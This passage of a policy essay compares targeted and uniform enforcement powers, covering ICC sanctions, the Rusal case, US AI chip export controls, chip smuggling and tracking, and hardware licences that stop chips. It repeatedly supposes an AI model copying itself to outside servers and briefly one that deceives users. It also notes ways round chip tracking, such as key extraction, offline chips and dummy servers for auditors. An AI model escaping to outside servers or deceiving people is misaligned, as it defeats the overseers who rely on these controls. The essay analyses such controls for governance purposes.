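The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined it. On 6 February 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which authorised sanctions on the court's officials. In the order, Trump accused the court of exceeding its jurisdiction and abusing its power, in particular by issuing arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court*.

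The government first listed the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and then judges. In June 2025 it listed four judges, two for authorising an investigation of possible war crimes by US forces in Afghanistan and two for authorising the warrants (JURIST, *US State Department imposes sanctions on four ICC officials*, 2025). Secretary of State Marco Rubio listed two more that December and openly gave their votes against Israel, in an appeal decided three days earlier, as one of the grounds (Rubio, *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel*, 2025). By August 2026 the list included nine of the eighteen judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former prosecutor and a staff lawyer, according to the court's statement *The ICC Strongly Rejects New US Sanctions Designations* (2026).

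The officials have had their assets frozen, their bank accounts cancelled and their access to technology platforms restricted, according to JURIST's *ICC judges sue Trump for unconstitutional sanctions* (2026). In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended its services to the court itself. Some of the banks were European and had no legal duty to follow US sanctions, so the account cancellations were partly overcompliance, as seen with other sanctions.

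Mark Ellis, who heads the International Bar Association (IBA), said the administration was acting for political reasons and seemed to want revenge on judges whose rulings had displeased it. The U.S. State Department, in *Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat* (2026), called the court corrupt, "fatally politicized" and a threat to state sovereignty.

The US objection to the International Criminal Court (ICC) includes a serious legal argument. In *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marc Weller explains that states have traditionally had to consent before an international body can judge them, and the United States has not consented. The court answers that it judges individuals, and that it has jurisdiction over crimes committed by anyone on its members' territory. Weller finds part of the court's reasoning "somewhat daring",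 but points out that any state may try foreigners for atrocities, and argues that states should be able to pool that power in a shared court.

A government with a good legal objection can still pursue it by improper means, so whether the sanctions are an abuse is partly a separate question. The order's declared aim was to stop the court from pursuing Americans and Israelis, and the listings serve that aim. But the order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president block transactions to deal with an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. In June 2026 Prost and two other judges sued. Their brief, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), argues that there is no national emergency, that the act does not authorise breaches of international law, and that the listings are arbitrary. The critics' best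 evidence is the grounds for the December listings, because a sanction can't undo a vote a judge has already cast and can only punish that judge or frighten the others.

American courts have so far protected Americans who work with the ICC. Two law professors won a permanent injunction on free-speech grounds, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *U.S. Court Bars Enforcement of Sanctions that Undermine the Rule of Law* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC* reports that the same judge, Jesse Furman, later barred sanctions on two American rights groups. But an injunction of this kind does not help the foreign officials on the list, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law noted of an earlier one. Like Iraqis under the UN embargo, those officials cannot vote out the government responsible.

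On 9 October 2026 the United States listed the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. Quell (2026), in *'Piece by piece'*, reports that this cuts the court off from American financial services, technology companies and the dollar. Rubio said publicly, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC", according to Lee (2026), in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*. The Treasury issued four licences. One allows the transactions needed to keep the court running for 180 days, until early April 2027, and the others cover information technology, pensions and detainees. The State Department said the delay was meant to let the court's members show "meaningful progress" on American concerns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The sanctions are therefore a way to bargain with about 125 governments as well as to disable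 the court.

Those governments have a possible countermeasure in the EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with specified foreign sanctions. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) called for its immediate use, arguing that banks, insurers and technology firms risk American penalties for dealing with the court. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, also wants the Commission to act before the licence expires. In November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort, and the Commission had set no date, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). If the statute were used, European banks would break European law by obeying Washington and risk losing access to dollars by refusing.

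### Rusal

The opposite problem arises when too many other people depend on the target. On 6 April 2018 the US Treasury listed the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and companies it said he owned or controlled, including Rusal, which produced about 6 per cent of the world's aluminium. The Treasury's complaint was with Deripaska and the Russian government, and it listed Rusal because of who controlled it.

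Aluminium rose from about $2,000 a tonne to a peak above $2,700 within two weeks. Buyers everywhere were afraid to buy Rusal's metal, and the London Metal Exchange stopped accepting new deliveries of it. Rusal also owned Aughinish, an Irish refinery that supplied much of Europe's alumina, which smelters turn into aluminium. As a result, factories that had never dealt with Russia faced shortages.

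European governments pressed Washington to relent. On 23 April, seventeen days after the listing, the Treasury extended the deadline for ending business with Rusal from June to October and said the company could escape sanctions if Deripaska gave up control. Prices fell sharply that day. The Treasury then postponed the deadline several more times while Gregory Barker, a former British energy minister who chaired Rusal's parent company, EN+, negotiated terms. EN+ also hired Washington lobbyists.

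The Treasury announced a deal in December. Deripaska would cut his stake in EN+ from about 70 per cent to just under 45 per cent and control no more than 35 per cent of the votes. Most of the directors would be independent, he would receive no dividends while under sanctions, and the companies would be audited and report regularly. Deripaska himself stayed on the list.

Critics in Congress thought the terms left Deripaska too much influence. Some of his shares went to VTB, a Russian state bank itself under US restrictions, and others to a charitable foundation he had set up. The *New York Times* reported that Deripaska and his allies would together still own a majority of EN+, and that the share transfers would relieve him of large debts. The Treasury replied that the limits on voting mattered more than the number of shares. The House of Representatives voted 362 to 53 to keep the sanctions,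 but opponents of the deal in the Senate got only 57 of the 60 votes they needed. The Treasury removed Rusal and EN+ from the sanctions list on 27 January 2019.

The threat of ruin forced Deripaska to give up formal control of a major company, which can be seen as a success. But the Treasury began to retreat before he had conceded anything, and what had changed in those seventeen days was the price of aluminium. Rusal's importance to its customers helped it get relief, while Deripaska challenged his own listing in the American courts and lost.

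### What delay would mean for AI

The legal safeguards that helped Kadi most were the right to reasons and a reviewer whose recommendation takes effect unless it is overruled unanimously. Both would suit an authority that can halt AI developers, but its appeals would need to be faster. A frozen bank account keeps most of its value, whereas an AI developer that stops work loses customers and staff while its models fall behind. Even the ten months the Ombudsperson takes would probably ruin a small company, so winning the appeal would help it very little.

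When a danger is moving fast, such as a model copying itself to outside servers, the authority can't leave the model running for months while the developer appeals, or give the developer 180 days to wind it down. The 2008 Kadi judgment offers a reasonable compromise, in which the authority acts without warning and gives its reasons straight afterwards. The halt could lapse after, say, fourteen days unless an independent reviewer saw the evidence and agreed to extend it.

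Under that default, a dangerous model might restart because the investigation was slow. But if the halt continued until the developer disproved the case against it, an innocent company could go out of business while it waited. Compensation for unjustified halts would make the choice easier, although an authority that had to pay for its mistakes might act more slowly. Drafters of the US bills on AI shutdowns face the same choice when they set the terms of appeal.

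The reviewer would also need access to the evidence. A cloud company ordered to cut off a developer would be enforcing a decision without having seen the evidence for it, much as the EU did with Kadi. An appeal against the cloud company would achieve little, so the developer would need to be able to challenge the authority that gave the order.

Besides appealing formally, large developers could, like Rusal, point to the hospitals, businesses and foreign governments that relied on them, and those customers would lobby on their behalf. A small laboratory would have only the formal appeal. A targeted power could therefore fall most heavily on the companies whose closure would matter least to others, even if the largest developers were more dangerous.

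The reviewer would also need protection from whoever holds the power. Prost's office could overrule governments on the UN list partly because it answered to no single government. A government willing to cut off judges' bank accounts and software over their rulings could do the same to members of an international panel that refused to approve an AI shutdown or ordered one against a favoured company.

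## Export controls on AI chips: countries, companies and tracked chips

The United States restricts exports of AI chips mainly to keep China from training and running the most advanced AI systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. It has based these decisions on the chip's performance, the country it is going to and the identity of the buyer. BIS also issued a rule that sorted nearly every country into three tiers, but never enforced it. Congress is now considering a bill that would make exporters verify where individual chips are.

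An export control can't stop a chip that is already running. If a developer's model started copying itself to outside servers, refusing that developer new chips would make no difference for months. But BIS has run these controls for four years, so there is a record of whom they restrict, whom they miss and who has tried to influence them.

### Thresholds and countries

In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia and its competitor AMD by letter that they now needed a licence to export their best data-centre chips to China. Such a notice, called an is-informed letter, binds only the company that receives it, and BIS can send one without publishing a rule. On 7 October BIS issued a general rule that required a licence for chips that passed two thresholds, one for processing speed and one of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The rule also covered chips made in Taiwan, because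 the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which came close to the leading American models at the end of 2024.

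In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and began to rely mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = *T* × *b*

Here *T* is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, and *b* is the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence, as do some weaker ones that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of that density needed a licence. The H20 also had very fast memory, which matters a great deal for running finished models. In April 2025 the government sent Nvidia another is-informed letter, about the H20.

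A numerical threshold is hard to use against one company, but it applies regardless of what the buyer wants the chip for. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scored about 5,300, which was above the threshold, so Nvidia had to make a slower version for China. A Chinese university that models the weather needs the same licence as a military laboratory. Companies can also design chips to score just below any published threshold. The 2023 revision extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, but those companies could still rent restricted chips in someone else's data centre abroad.

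### Named companies

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide which organisations to list. They can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company listed, much as a single government could on the early UN terrorism list. Congress has exempted these decisions from the law under which people normally challenge federal agencies in court. A listed company can ask the same officials to reconsider, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that the paperwork takes 15 hours.

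Naming companies one at a time leaves gaps. BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. In the meantime, the subsidiaries could buy American products that Inspur could not. A company can also register a new name faster than officials can find and list it.

The list sometimes also catches the wrong people. In June 2024 BIS listed eight addresses in Hong Kong because shell companies kept using them, so an honest tenant there now needs a licence too. In October 2025 it listed Chinese subsidiaries of Arrow Electronics, a large American distributor, because American components had turned up in the drones of Iranian-backed groups. BIS let Arrow resume normal business ten days after the company took action, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2025). A small foreign trader with no American parent would be unlikely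 to get such a quick decision.

At the end of September 2025 BIS tried to close the subsidiary gap with its affiliates rule. The rule automatically applies the same restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together hold at least 50 per cent. It covers a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another, but not a firm whose only listed owner holds 49 per cent. An owner can therefore free a subsidiary by selling enough shares to fall below the threshold, much as Oleg Deripaska did with Rusal. The rule can also hurt an innocent partner who owns the other half of a joint venture.

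The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. After Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce, China suspended new controls on rare-earth minerals and BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the same truce. As with Rusal's aluminium, the target's side controlled something the enforcing country needed, in this case rare-earth minerals. Neither the suspension nor its extension depended on how the subsidiaries had behaved.

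### Tiers for the whole world

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries. The rule let eighteen close allies buy chips almost freely and blocked nearly all sales to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes.

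All other countries were in a middle tier, and each could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies that passed a security review could buy chips outside this cap, and a company's orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year didn't count towards it.

Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel were all in the middle tier, even though none was a notable smuggling route. But smugglers could have exploited the exemption for small orders. Thirty shell companies ordering 1,700 chips each could have obtained 51,000, more than a whole country's cap.

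The rule came closer than any other chip control to burdening everyone, and the reaction was roughly what Justice Jackson would have predicted. Chip companies and foreign governments protested, and in May 2025, days before most of its requirements were to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Officials then had more discretion. They negotiated separately with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and later approved large sales to one favoured company in each country. A general rule restrains officials only while they keep it, and they may prefer case-by-case deals.

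### The rules in December 2026

The newest restrictions took effect on 19 November 2026 and cover rented computing. Before then, Chinese companies could use advanced chips remotely even though the United States restricted physical sales to China (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to close that route, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

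According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing (roughly 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator with four separate sites could presumably supply 11 million TPP from each, 44 million in all, as long as it didn't connect them.

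The rule also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying buyers if they or their parent companies have headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without the licence that a Singaporean competitor needs. There is a reasonable case for this distinction, since American officials can more easily audit and prosecute an American company. But it also favours one group of competitors, like the truck limits in Stigler's example.

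| Control | What it singles out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance thresholds | Powerful chips going to certain countries | In force, with five countries added in November |
| Remote-access rule | Data centres with large Chinese customers | In force since 19 November |
| Entity List | Named organisations | In force |
| Affiliates rule | Firms in which listed organisations hold at least half | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
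| AI Diffusion Rule | Nearly every country, by tier | BIS has repealed most of it |

The remote-access rule is the closest these controls have come to stopping computing that is already under way. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would affect their future supply of chips, but BIS has no way to shut off the service directly.

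### How many chips reach China anyway

Smugglers diverted more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. That would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

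American indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes give a minimum for the total number smuggled. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security use statistical models to estimate how many more went undetected, but these estimates are very uncertain. With 100,000 chips in known schemes, the true total would be 200,000 if half of all smuggling went undetected and a million if 90 per cent did. The Center for a New American Security's estimate for 2024 alone ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a middle value of 140,000. The evidence that a great many chips were smuggled is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

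Smuggling is easy partly because Nvidia often doesn't deal with the final buyer. Its chips are made in Asia and may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom can divert them. Most of these transactions happen far from American police. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with an American server maker over servers that had gone to China through a company in South-East Asia. The prosecutors alleged that the group had set out dummy servers for auditors to find.

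The largest disputed case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. BIS began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had routed Nvidia chips to China, and the Justice Department later took over. Nobody has announced charges. Megaspeed has said it takes its obligations under US export law "extremely seriously", according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November over national-security concerns but was back in the job by the end of the month.

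Smuggling also shifts the burden of the controls toward those who comply. A Chinese company willing to break American law, or to pay somebody who will, can get chips at a higher price, while a law-abiding hospital or university goes without.

### Lobbying and paid licences

Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, so it had a strong reason to oppose the controls. Its campaign to keep selling the H20 chip there failed at first. Huang attended a dinner with Trump in early April 2025, but days later the government still required a licence to export the chip, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly on stock it could no longer sell. Huang met Trump again in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

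In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. It required independent testing in the United States and capped sales of each chip to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The government collected its share through a 25 per cent tariff on chips that entered the country for testing.

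The administration gave its own reasons for these decisions. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling China older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, warned that a ban would give the market to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Officials also connected the July decision to talks about rare-earth magnets. These arguments are fairly persuasive for the H20, since Chinese companies could replace at least some H20s with Huawei chips. They are weaker for the H200, because China had no comparable chip in large numbers.

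The payments are troubling even if the policy was right. A government that takes 25 per cent earns $2.5 billion when it licenses $10 billion of sales and nothing when it refuses. This gives the licensing authority a financial reason to ignore a danger, though it isn't capture in the usual sense, because the money goes to the Treasury. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, made much the same objection in August 2025. The US Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control law forbids charging for licence applications, which may be why the administration later turned to a tariff on imports.

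Companies sometimes lobby for tighter controls. In late 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft and Anthropic supported it. Both need enormous amounts of computing power, and Anthropic has long argued that exports to China endanger national security. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence act. Each side stood to gain from its position, but that doesn't show that either was insincere.

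A more direct allegation concerns the investigation of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) cites unnamed officials who told the *New York Times* that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the BIS investigators in August 2025. The general counsel reportedly told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission to do so. By the officials' account, the investigators declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book". The Commerce Department maintains that it handled the case that way. Later that year the case moved from BIS to the Justice Department, at the Justice Department's request.

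These events show that Nvidia had unusual access, but not that it controlled policy. China had leverage through rare earths, allied governments had objected to the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 restrictions went against Nvidia's commercial interests.

### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make diversion easier to detect. It would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a reliable way to check whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would allow data centre inspections, company attestations, or signals that reveal roughly where a chip is.

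The signal method works by timing. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key that no other device should have. Because nothing travels faster than light, the time between message and reply puts a limit on the distance between them:

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Here *d* is the distance, *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. It can't be in China, because even Hainan island in the far south is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A reply after 15 milliseconds only shows that the chip is within 2,250 kilometres. It might be in Hainan, or in Singapore on a slow connection.

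A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than light. The obvious ways around the check are to extract the secret key from the chip, which is difficult, or to keep the chip offline, which is easy but leaves a gap in the record for officials to investigate.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) assesses how well chip-tracking methods work and what they cost. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its authors, told Tavenner that the researchers had judged five kinds of method by whether the results were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four standards. Mailed-in chips, video inspections and inventory software all fell short on security. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. Feldgoise still thinks that signals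 have serious limitations and that inspections are useful for following up leads. Nobody can know how much smuggling either method would deter.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department could choose any one of the permitted methods, and that would be enough. The inspections need only be "periodic", and Rehman points out that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand. The dummy servers in the March indictment suggest this is a real weakness.

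The committee also lengthened the bill's deadlines. The May 2025 version gave the department 180 days to require the first security measures, and the March version gives it a year. A separate assessment of stronger measures would now be due two years after enactment, up from one, and the department would then have two more years to impose them. If the bill became law this December, the first requirements could come as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, assumes that industry pressure caused the change but has no direct evidence.

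The first stage of the March text requires a way to verify where a chip has gone, but not a kill switch. The second stage could go further. The May 2025 version required the department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could mean slowing them down or disabling them. The March text lets the Secretary of Commerce decide which "enhanced" mechanisms are appropriate, so that decision could change under a new secretary.

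The bill is not yet law. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills lawmakers were considering for the Senate version, and negotiators expected to release a final text in December.

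In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, a chipmakers' trade group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's own representatives had told him privately that they could meet them. Newsroom America notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

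On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to appear before Congress, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool it had introduced a year earlier. The tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and BIS uses the records in its audits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small fraction of the world's total. Nvidia gave "possible smuggling and diversion" as its reason for the requirement (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A private company therefore now decides whose chips must be tracked, and like BIS it distinguishes between American and foreign companies.

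### From locating a chip to disabling it

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, treated tracking and disabling chips as parts of the same threat. On 31 July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "back doors". It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. The regulator had commercial reasons to raise the alarm, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, but a buyer in any country might reasonably worry about hardware that a foreign government could switch off.

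Locating a chip and disabling it remotely require much of the same technology. To locate a chip, an authority needs a unique secret key inside the chip, a register of who owns it and where it belongs, and a way to contact it regularly. To disable the chip remotely, the authority would also need a mechanism inside it that can stop it from working. This mechanism is hard to add after a sale. Nvidia could include one in a software update, but the owner of a smuggled chip would have a strong reason not to install it.

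In a friendly country, an authority that knows where a chip is hardly needs a control mechanism inside the chip. Officials can order the data centre to disconnect the machine or tell Nvidia to stop supporting its owner, but they can do neither in China. Location data would therefore increase the US government's power over law-abiding companies more than its power over smugglers.

The March version of the Chip Security Act allows the Commerce Department to keep a register of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory because its records could help verify a future treaty. But an official could also use them to identify which sites to close to ruin a particular company. A court or an independent auditor could control access to the register, but the provisions Rehman quotes require neither.

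Foster told MIT Technology Review that next year he plans to introduce legislation that goes further than the current bill. It would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and the chips would have to pass a check before they could connect. This would provide most of what location tracking lacks, because officials could stop a chip by refusing its licence, without the cooperation of whoever had it.

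## Chips that stop without a licence

Bill Foster's planned law relies on a technique engineers call offline licensing. A chip works normally only while it has a current permission from an authority, and it slows down or stops when the permission runs out. Whether this power is targeted or uniform depends on the permissions the authority signs.

### How a licence runs out

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe three parts that any such system needs: a licence, a meter that counts the chip's work, and a way to throttle the chip. Intel already sells a simple commercial version, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain features of a processor. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains how the parts could work together on an AI chip:

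1. The chip generates a fresh random number, and its owner sends the number to the authority.
2. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key built into its circuits. The public key can confirm a signature but can't produce one, so the chip doesn't have to store a secret.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a set amount of work to its allowance. The next licence will need a new number, so each licence works only once.
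5. The chip reduces the allowance as it works and stops when none is left.

Some designs slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one from the think tank RAND that would cut the chip's performance to 1 per cent of normal.

Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers. A week has 604,800 seconds, so a week's work is

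10^15 × 604,800 ≈ 6 × 10^20 operations

A licence for that many operations lasts a week at full speed and two weeks at half speed. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that instead counts the ticks of the chip's internal clock, which track time in use more closely. Its sample licence allows 10^15 ticks, or just under a week at 1.7 billion ticks a second.

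*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls expiring permission the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it. If chips ran freely until they were sent a "stop" message in an emergency, the owner could block the message. Blocking messages to a licensed chip only makes it stop sooner, because its licence can't be renewed.

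The drawback of licences is that they take time to expire. If renewals of weekly licences are spread evenly over the week and the authority stops signing today, half the chips will stop within three and a half days and the last ones after seven. A model copying itself to outside servers could spread a long way in that time. Daily licences would shorten the wait to a day, but then any failure that kept the authority from replying for a day would stop every chip. Petrie (2025) recommends licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore communications by satellite or by physically carrying the data.

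### One chip or every chip

In Petrie's 2024 design, each licence names one chip by its identification number. Petrie describes two uses for this. If inspectors find that some chips are missing, the authority can refuse to license them. If a developer discovers that its AI has very dangerous capabilities, the authority can delay licences for everyone. The hardware is the same in both cases, so an authority that had announced a general halt could quietly go on licensing a favoured company.

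The power to stop chips becomes uniform if one signature licenses every chip. The authority could sign and publish a message allowing all chips to run until midnight on 12 December. Each chip would check the same signature and compare the date with its own clock. Any company could pass the message to any other, so the authority couldn't withhold it from just one company. Vitalik Buterin's weekly three-signature scheme works on this principle. But a shared signature prevents only selective licensing, so a government could still order a data centre to unplug one customer's machines.

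Licences that name a chip also make it easier to shut down a company without explanation. To stop a company today, a government usually has to issue an order, which the company can challenge. A licensing authority could get the same result by not answering a renewal request, and the company would not get the kind of reasons that Yassin Kadi won in court. To address this, a law could make renewal automatic unless the authority publishes grounds for refusing. Petrie and colleagues want authorities to be able to prove which licences they have issued. A government suspected of exempting its own chips would need to prove that it hadn't issued a licence, which is harder.

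Nobody has settled who the authority should be. Petrie thinks it probably shouldn't be the chip manufacturers, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity, though they could distribute licences that someone else had approved.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

The 2024 design would have used firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. Petrie thought existing chips could receive it within a year, and that the H100 probably had the necessary security features. But firmware offers limited protection against someone with physical access to the chip. The 2025 design therefore builds the locks into the circuits.

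The design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary function, such as sending data left or right at a junction, and that function stops when the block's allowance runs out. Every block generates its own random number and needs its own licence. An attacker would have to overcome most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas many security systems fail as soon as someone finds one weak point.

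The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari considers 40,000 a tight limit once designers add protection against physical attacks, but blocks four times the size would still use just 2 per cent of the transistors.

Petrie is more concerned about other costs:

- **Design work.** The blocks would complicate the layout of the chip, and manufacturers would have to do much of the work themselves.
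- **Outgoing data.** The random numbers add up to about 10 kilobytes, which could worry the owners of data centres that they deliberately keep off the internet. At 16 bytes a number, 10 kilobytes is enough for about 600 blocks, and a chip with 10,000 would send 160 kilobytes.
- **Faults.** A defective block could stop a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have a 1 per cent chance, and a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year. Petrie expects manufacturers to limit such faults with the methods they already use for other components.

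This design is targeted, because each licence is tied to one block's number. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day. That would require two billion signed licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials couldn't consider these individually, so software would have to approve nearly all of them. The officials would probably keep a list of owners to refuse, which would have the same problems as a sanctions list.

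### Common rules and discretionary licences

Petrie and colleagues propose a chip that, unlike a simple off switch, could distinguish between some kinds of work. They call the technology flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Their paper is the first of a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research funder, and builds on an idea from co-author David Dalrymple.

Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case with a second, simpler processor called the guarantee processor, which would have access to the data and instructions going in and out. Trying to open the case would erase the secret keys inside and could permanently disable the chip. The design would be open source so rival governments could check it for hidden controls.

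Owners could use the guarantee processor just to prove claims about their work. A developer might show that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure. The processor could also enforce a ruleset, a set of conditions that applies equally to every device carrying it. One rule might block devices from sending the weights of any large model to hardware outside the system. If the rule worked, it would keep the self-copying model from reaching an outside server, and no official would have to decide which developer was dangerous.

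Petrie and colleagues argue that because a ruleset is generally the same for everyone, the people who set it can't easily exert arbitrary power over any one actor. This is close to Justice Jackson's argument for general laws. But they also allow "discretionary enforcement mechanisms", such as licences for individual owners, to deal with conduct that the chip can't detect. An AI model that searches software for security flaws may do the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. The chip can't detect whether a developer has lied to a regulator either.

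This exception could cover many of the reasons a government would order a halt. Testers might find that a model deceives its users, or intelligence officers might learn that a customer works for a terrorist group. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that early versions could test automatically whether an advanced model is safe, since nobody can yet define safety precisely enough. A system that began with general rules would therefore probably need some discretion from the start.

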